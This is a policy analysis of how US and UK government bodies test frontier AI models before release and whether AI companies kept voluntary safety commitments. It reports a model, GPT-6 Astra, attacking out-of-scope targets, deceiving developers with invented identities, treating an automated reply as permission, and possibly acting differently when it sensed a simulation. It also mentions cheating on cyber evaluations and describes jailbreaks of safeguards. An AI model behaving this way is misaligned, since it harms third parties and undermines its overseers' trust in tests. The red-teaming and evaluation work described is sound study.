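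Accounts of the rejected draft conflict. The Next Web describes a mandatory 90-day review and says the draft gave the government formal authority to evaluate models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, finds only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, and it left the commerce secretary out of the consultations.

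BGR is more likely to be right about the May text. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed order as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, and Pompilio would probably have noticed a change from compulsory to voluntary review. Tom's Hardware mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made vetting mandatory, so The Next Web may have confused two drafts. If so, the government had already lost compulsory review before the final round of changes, in which it lost up to 60 days of testing time.

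For testers, the difference between 14 and 30 days may matter more than the difference between 30 and 90. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, just enough to cover the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, while 14 days contain only ten.

### The framework nobody has published

The order left most of the practical details to a framework due by 1 August. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed, without giving details, that the administration had finalised it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI went to Washington to discuss it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the companies were reviewing a "current draft", that it was unclear whether the text was final, and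 that the White House had no plans to publish it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose reaction gave Forlini's article its headline, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. People can accept voluntary rules if they can see who follows them, and secret rules if they trust someone to enforce them. Under this framework, the public can't check whether a company has followed the rules, and officials have no stated way to make it comply.

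The press has reported some of the contents. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* relays Politico's reporting that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI saw a draft in advance and sent joint comments. They asked to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a product, often by giving each to a different group of users) during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. This could be harmless if the groups are the company's own staff, but if they include customers, some members of the public might use a version of a model before the government had tested it. The published reports don't make clear which kind of testing the White House had in mind.

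The framework also reportedly applies only to proprietary models, not open ones. Campus Technology argues that this will be hard to defend if open models approach the hacking abilities of the best closed ones. The exclusion means open models miss early testing, which matters most for them because nobody can recall them after release. The practical case for the exclusion is that anyone, including the NSA, can download an open model and test it without an agreement, though by then everyone else has it too.

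Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, wrote to the administration on 3 August asking for a public framework. They wanted to know how officials would decide that a model was a security risk, which agencies would be responsible, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days but would accept a classified annex. This division seems sensible, since publishing details such as the appeals procedure would be of little help to hackers.

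On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties about which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There has been no public sign since then that the administration has released or replaced it.

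The process may still be working. Companies were sharing models with the government before the framework existed, and the framework may have made this more regular. According to Forlini, Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. But the public has no way of knowing whether the government had the model for a week or the full 30 days.

### UK AISI's access

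UK AISI also depends on the companies' consent, because it has no legal power to demand a model. In practice, major developers have given it models before release and let it attack their safeguards.

There seems to be no public minimum for that access, such as a number of days or a right to test the final version. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the companies fell short with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the institute had for less than a week, or with GPT-5.5, whose repaired safeguards it could not properly check.

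In September 2026 the institute risked getting no access to some new models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the two companies would not give it their latest models, and wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported the same day that the White House wanted an American review to come first. No law required the companies to give the institute access, whether or not they wanted to, so the British government could only ask them, or Washington, to reconsider.

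Better drafting would not fully fix this weakness. The most capable models UK AISI tests come mainly from American companies, which have to worry more about their own government than about Britain's. A written agreement with a fixed notice period would make a refusal more visible and embarrassing, but probably wouldn't outweigh a request from the White House.

### The White House accord of September 2026

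On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, though neither was part of CAISI's announcements in 2024 or May 2026.

The accord is about how companies monitor their own models. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the White House announced after a meeting with the signatories on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By the same day, it is to announce a process for internal controls, including some to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will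 aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

None of these promises requires a company to give the government access to its models. Officials will meet company representatives and may hear about their progress, but the auditor works for the company, and the White House has not announced that auditors must send their findings to any agency. The accord therefore doesn't replace the CAISI agreements or the June framework.

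The accord may still lead to better testing by private evaluators. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, and linked them to its promise under the accord to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can get model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs, and can talk to the engineers responsible. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

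That access is deeper than any publicly described for CAISI or UK AISI. Government testers may have similar access under unpublished terms. If they don't, OpenAI is giving private groups information that would also help government testers, such as how it trained the model and which warnings its monitors raised. CAISI and UK AISI could reasonably ask for the same information.

The table applies the four tests of a commitment to what is public about each arrangement.

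| Arrangement | Specific about models, versions and timing? | Can outsiders see whether companies keep it? | Does an adverse finding have a consequence? | Does breaking it cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Partly: testing before and after release, but no public list of models or versions and no minimum time | Rarely: no public text and no full list of tests | None known; companies may improve a model voluntarily | No known penalty |
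| June 2026 order and its framework | Partly: up to 30 days before partners get the model, but a classified threshold and no stated version | No: the framework remains secret | None in the order, though agencies keep their other legal powers | Nothing in the order; a company might anger officials |
| UK AISI's access | No public minimum; access varies between releases | Sometimes, when the institute or a company publishes results | None required; UK AISI cannot delay a release | No legal penalty |
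| September 2026 accord | Specific dates for auditors, controls and board review, but no government access to models | Partly: outsiders can check public announcements, but not necessarily what auditors find | None announced | No known penalty beyond embarrassment |

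## What government testers have found and whether it was fixed

Companies have usually tested a model heavily before government testers get it. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biology safeguards in 2025, not including UK AISI's work. Government testing is useful if it finds faults that the other testing missed, and more useful if someone then fixes them and checks the fix.

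The British and American institutes used to publish some of their results together. They released a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and another on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, both covering tests from before release. They seem to have stopped publishing joint reports on American models. The British AI Security Institute's list of its posts, which runs to late October 2026, shows none after the o1 report. The next joint evaluation on the list, from July 2026, is of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that trailed the leading American ones at hacking. The two institutes kept testing American models together, but in 2025 the public learned the details from the companies.

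### Faults the companies had missed

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff got early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and pose as the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then found a way past those protections too. The complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

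This is good evidence that government testers can find what a company has missed. The attack required knowledge of both ordinary computer security and the weaknesses of AI agents, and CAISI had experts in both on one team. But customers were already using the product, so early access did not spare them the risk. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI tried the attack again after the repair.

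UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards lasted longer, beginning in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers got prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so the testers could attack the remaining ones separately. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked again.

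UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses serious enough for a detailed report. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its rules, and it trained its classifiers further. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the whole system had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user who tried it would probably have lost their account.

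The testers had advantages that a criminal would not have, including inside information and freedom from account bans. Some of the weaknesses they found would have been much harder for anyone else to find. The findings are therefore a poor guide to how easily a stranger could have misused the products, but giving testers these advantages was an efficient way to find weaknesses to fix.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both government bodies tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect and block jailbreaks. They could attack anything from an unprotected model to one with every safeguard on, and they could see the classifiers' scores during testing. During critical periods they were in touch with Anthropic's staff every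 day.

Anthropic lists five kinds of weakness that the testers found, some before release and some after. It had patched one, and another, a universal jailbreak, led it to rebuild the architecture of its safeguards rather than just block that attack. Two more led to better detection, and Anthropic was still using the fifth to improve its safeguards when it published the list. The rebuild is the best evidence here that the testers found something important, because a company probably wouldn't rebuild its safeguards over a fault it considered minor.

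Nearly all of this information comes from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies for the details, and so does AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Both bodies could have disputed the companies' accounts but recommended them instead, which is some evidence that the accounts are accurate. But the companies chose which cases to describe, and they are unlikely to include any in which they ignored a warning.

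### A repair that UK AISI could not check

The outcome with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 was less satisfactory. As Transformer reported, OpenAI was relying on the model's safeguards to refuse dangerous hacking requests from the public, while allowing vetted users to ask for more. UK AISI got past those safeguards with its six-hour universal jailbreak but could not properly check OpenAI's fix.

A single successful attack shows that safeguards have a hole, so six hours was enough time. Showing that a repair works is much harder, because testers have to try hard to break it and keep failing. They also have to try variations, since a filter may catch the attack it was built for and miss a similar one. Claude Fable 5 went through weeks of joint testing before launch but still came under US restrictions later.

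GPT-5.5 was fairly well protected by the standard of earlier models, even though UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that UK AISI concluded in December 2025 that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A less expert attacker would take longer, and OpenAI might notice and close the account. However, UK AISI also rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks, so a jailbreak of it would be more dangerous than one of an older model that took just as long to find.

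A full check would probably have to cover more than one product, because a jailbreak that fails in ChatGPT might still work through the API if the protections differ. OpenAI added information about API safeguards to GPT-5.5's system card the day after the release.

### What ten attempts can show

Some government tests measure what a model can do, so they may not find a fault for the company to fix. UK AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to *That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute tested the model with hacking puzzles and two simulated networks. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

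The harder exercise was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The results supported Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but the company had already announced that decision and put it into effect when the institute published them.

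Three in ten sounds like a success rate of 30%, but ten attempts measure a rate very roughly. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. A 95% confidence interval leaves out the values of p that would make the observed result very unlikely. If p were about 7%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of three or more successes in ten. If p were about 65%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. The interval therefore runs from roughly 7% to 65%. Mythos Preview might break into this network once in fifteen tries or nearly twice in three, and ten attempts can't settle which.

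A short test with no successes is even easier to misread. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as about 26%, and an attacker could try again after each failure. That figure is the one-sided 95% upper limit, found by solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, where p is the success rate.

The table shows what more attempts would settle.

| Attempts | 95% interval if 30% succeed | Highest plausible rate if none succeed (one-sided 95%) |
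|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% to 65% | 26% |
| 30 | 15% to 49% | 10% |
| 100 | 21% to 40% | 3% |
| 300 | 25% to 36% | 1% |

Testers need roughly four times as many attempts to halve the width of the interval. They can learn more from a few attempts by recording partial progress, as UK AISI did when it counted steps.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The institute concluded that testing a later version of the same model can change its estimates of what the best models can do.

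The Cooling Tower result is strong evidence for that, because a model is very unlikely to complete a whole network attack by luck. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weaker evidence. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more would turn up in about a quarter of such comparisons. Testers would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but this doesn't show that it was as good as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint.

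More attempts would not fix the test's other problems. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so even a perfect score would not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. The institute also expected the model to do better with a larger token budget, so the measured rate was probably too low. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check how a model succeeded before counting the success.

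### When the company's test and the government's disagreed

OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra.

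UK AISI tested Astra before its release and got the opposite ranking. It gave the models a simulated security exercise, with the classifiers that normally block hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on a target outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

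The smallest equal number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48. If UK AISI ran each model that many times, Astra completed the attack 14 times and Sol 3 times. The 95% intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, and a difference this large between the two models would rarely arise by chance. The difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 would be much less certain, because a model with a true rate of about 6% could still complete no attacks in 48 runs.

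It is less clear how badly Astra was behaving. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person given such a vague answer might also go too far. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

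OpenAI and UK AISI could both be right about the situations they tested. The institute drew on earlier incidents, and it had one of its own in July 2026, when it found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. A tester who has seen a particular failure can build a simulation to look for it in the next model. This is a good reason to have more than one group testing, since each will have seen different failures. The institute's main caution about the Astra result is that the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and acted differently as a result, and running the same simulation more often would not rule that out.

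OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Socket, the launch announcement left out the independent findings, though the system card described tests in which Astra attempted these attacks. UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, so for more than three weeks, anyone who had read only the announcement had a more favorable picture of the model.

OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks, but UK AISI tested with the classifiers off, so its 29.2% does not show how often an attack would get through in the finished product. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. It based this monitoring on its internal system, so it may not have been responding to UK AISI. The institute thinks that monitoring and sandboxing may both be necessary, and warns that they could become less reliable as models improve.

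### The network that was supposed to last

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute expected no model released in 2026 to get through. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two models had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An unrelated technical problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its attempts.

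Twelve attempts are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds in this test. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, so its true rate is probably higher. More attempts would have been fairly cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a hundred attempts would cost around $17,000, not counting staff and the simulated network.

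But in every attempt, a mistake in the network's setup gave both models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended. The institute plans to correct the mistake and to test models from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. The simulated company also had no security staff watching for intruders, and UK AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security advisory agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

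OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking help and users had to pass extra security checks for wider access. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks when the findings appeared. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* notes that the findings support OpenAI's conclusion that both models meet its Critical threshold for hacking.

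The confirmation was still useful to people outside OpenAI, whether or not the company changed anything. The prime minister saw the findings before publication. The NCSC told organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and that they should disconnect any system that didn't need to be online. OpenAI could have given the same warning, but a hospital or a bank has more reason to believe an agency that isn't selling a model.

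### Which repairs anyone has checked

The table compares the published findings that called for some kind of repair or protection.

| Finding | Before or after release? | The company's response | Did the testers check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | After | Repaired them within one business day | OpenAI mentions no retest |
| Weaknesses in OpenAI's biology safeguards (UK AISI) | Testing continued through two releases | Changed the product, its enforcement and its classifiers | Yes, in repeated rounds |
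| Weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers (CAISI and UK AISI) | Both | Patched, improved and partly redesigned them | They got newer versions to test, but Anthropic gives no retest results |
| Universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 (UK AISI) | Before | Said it had repaired the fault; other outside testers attacked the final version | No |
| Out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra (UK AISI) | Before | Uses safeguards and monitoring to block them | UK AISI's published figures are from tests with the classifiers off |

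The biology work is the strongest case for government testing, because UK AISI attacked successive versions and judged that the safeguards had improved. No law required this work. The GPT-5.5 example shows that a finding is much more useful when the testers can check the fix.

Most government results never become public. NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but did not include any of the results. Unpublished testing can still improve a product. In July 2025, CAISI helped OpenAI remove two serious flaws from ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI did not publish its account until 12 September. Keeping the flaws secret until they were fixed was sensible, since announcing them earlier would have helped attackers.

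That reply is a good reason to delay publication, but a weaker reason never to publish. It also doesn't show how often testing leads to a repair. Forty evaluations might have led to two hundred repairs or only two, and the published cases probably look better than average because the companies selected many of them. Once repairs were in place, a company could report for each model how many serious faults government testers had found, how many it had repaired, and how many of those repairs the testers had checked. Companies could do this whatever CAISI is free to publish, and the numbers would be of almost no use to an attacker.

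## Whether companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that took little effort, such as joining a forum or publishing a policy. They have broken some that set a deadline or clearly required them to publish something. Several companies have also rewritten promises that might eventually have stopped them from releasing a model, and many other promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether the companies kept them.

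### Promises kept, at least on paper

The most detailed check covers the promises companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models, and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13.3%.

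Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which it would probably want to do anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, thanks to their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The individual scores it describes fit 17%.)

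A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, but the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to describe how. Some high scores are too generous. The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models that produce either, so they passed by default.

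Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 75.6% of them before discussing the rest. But about half the answers were yes, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance alone. The scores also don't measure whether a company did anything it wouldn't have done without the promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report what they have done about each commitment, for example six months after signing.

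Twelve companies kept the promise they made at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%. The median for all twelve was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

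The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, and they scored what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do. They work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an AI company with ties to the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third with 24%. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 policy. Still, the low scores show how little a company had to promise in its framework to meet the commitment it made at Seoul. For instance, none of the twelve frameworks commits the company to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

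### Promises broken

Some companies published no framework at all, although they had promised in Seoul to do so by the summit in France. Stelling and colleagues name six such signatories: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight out of twenty. On either count, at least 30% of the signatories broke the Seoul promise that was easiest to check.

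Mistral told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's safety index penalises open models, because the businesses that run them choose which safety controls to build in (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That is a reason to write a different kind of framework, but it doesn't excuse promising a framework and then not publishing it.

The best-documented lapse by a leading developer is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Google said the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins" but published no safety report with it. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing report in April, a spokesperson said the model had been through "pre-release testing". Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, said the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the production version. But TIME reported that Google had already offered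 the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published a model card 22 days after the release, but it had only a brief section on safety. At 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with test results, which mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

On 29 August, about 60 British parliamentarians, some of them from the devolved legislatures, signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) came from PauseAI UK, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The signatories cited the Seoul promise to disclose how outsiders such as governments take part in testing. They asked Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to say who had tested each model and when.

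Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But the company also told TIME that UK AISI had received the model only after its release. The spokesperson's statement was accurate, but it could have led readers to assume, wrongly, that UK AISI had checked the model before release.

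Google probably did not break the Seoul commitments by giving UK AISI the model late, because the commitments never promised governments early access. Its failure to say publicly for five months whether a government had tested the model is much harder to defend, because it had promised to disclose this. The late safety report is a less clear-cut breach, because the commitments set no deadline for reports. The parliamentarians more or less conceded this by asking for a timetable.

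PauseAI UK's director said the group focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London, so the letter isn't evidence that Google was the worst offender. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its research partnership with UK AISI. Fortune (2025) lists three subjects: monitoring the reasoning that models write out, the social and emotional effects of AI, and its effects on employment. This research may well be useful, but it does not provide the requested timetable.

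### Promises too vague to judge

In spring 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report said that Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful public model, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied: "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

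The AI Security Institute gave a more positive account in 2024, saying that it had tested one advanced model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts could be true, since one company may have handed over a model while the others were still in talks.

It is unclear whether the other companies broke a promise, because the sources disagree about what was promised and even about who promised it. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* relays a complaint from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the "agreed" access. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that made the commitment. Meta isn't on that list, so it may not have promised anything. Anthropic may have agreed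 only to cooperate in some way, not to submit every new model.

Access improved later that year. Hersey (2024) reported in November that the UK AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models in its first year without any statutory powers, though the total may include models that were already on sale. Anthropic had by then overcome the difficulties Clark referred to, since the institute tested its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

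The word "frontier" raises a similar problem. In 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", and pointed out that its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. This argument is reasonable, since tests of the stronger models should reveal most of the dangers of a weaker one, but it lets the company decide which of its products the promise covers.

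Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their passages on pausing development. A company that promised only to consider a pause can keep its word by discussing one, even if it never pauses.

### Promises withdrawn before they came due

A company can also change a promise before having to act on it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which summarizes TIME's reporting, suggests that the remaining commitment depends on Anthropic believing both that it is leading the AI race and that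 the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. One executive was blunter about why the company dropped the pledge, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft, told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models.

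Anthropic openly withdrew the pledge and explained why, so strictly speaking it didn't break it. The previous version had already reserved the right to lower the required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. But Anthropic gave up the promise because rivals were racing ahead. A promise to pause is most valuable in that situation, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on. Outsiders could compare the old and new versions, but they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had been close to having to pause.

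The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below the company's thresholds. That promise makes no exception for competition. In July 2026, Anthropic still cited its scaling policy as one of the ways it was meeting the Seoul commitments. It could argue that it sets its own thresholds and hasn't crossed them. But it can change the policy whenever it likes, and had published three more versions by the end of May.

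The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. Readers may want to discount the grades for that reason, but the frameworks are public, so anyone can compare the versions.

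Stelling and colleagues made this comparison for two companies. Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release by how little risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. If several companies reason like this, when one lowers its standard, the others can use that as an excuse to lower theirs.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the final version in August did not. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. xAI may have had other reasons for removing them. But xAI and Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic, did not clearly explain their changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something or were avoiding a problem.

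### Releases that companies held back

Companies sometimes give up a launch. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Outsiders could check part of this reasoning. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement. The model's success in a simulated network attack suggests that Anthropic's warning was more than marketing.

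It is less clear that a promise influenced the decision to hold back Mythos Preview. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it didn't require the company to hold the model back. Doing so also had limited downsides for Anthropic. Large organisations got the model, the company got a good deal of publicity, and by June it was offering the public Claude Fable 5, a related model with extra safeguards.

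OpenAI made a similar decision in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The public couldn't test the model to verify this, but OpenAI's explanation is credible because UK AISI had seen the earlier GPT-6 Astra attack out-of-scope targets in simulations.

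By mid-November, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have fixed the fault in that time, but the release of a successor doesn't prove that it did.

Both companies lost sales to avoid a danger, which counts against the view that they will release anything they can sell. But they also had self-interested reasons to avoid it. A model that attacks targets its user never mentioned is a bad product and could lead to lawsuits, and by September companies had seen the government restrict a model it was worried about. These decisions are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if outside testers thought a model was dangerous and its own staff disagreed.

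### When keeping a promise pays

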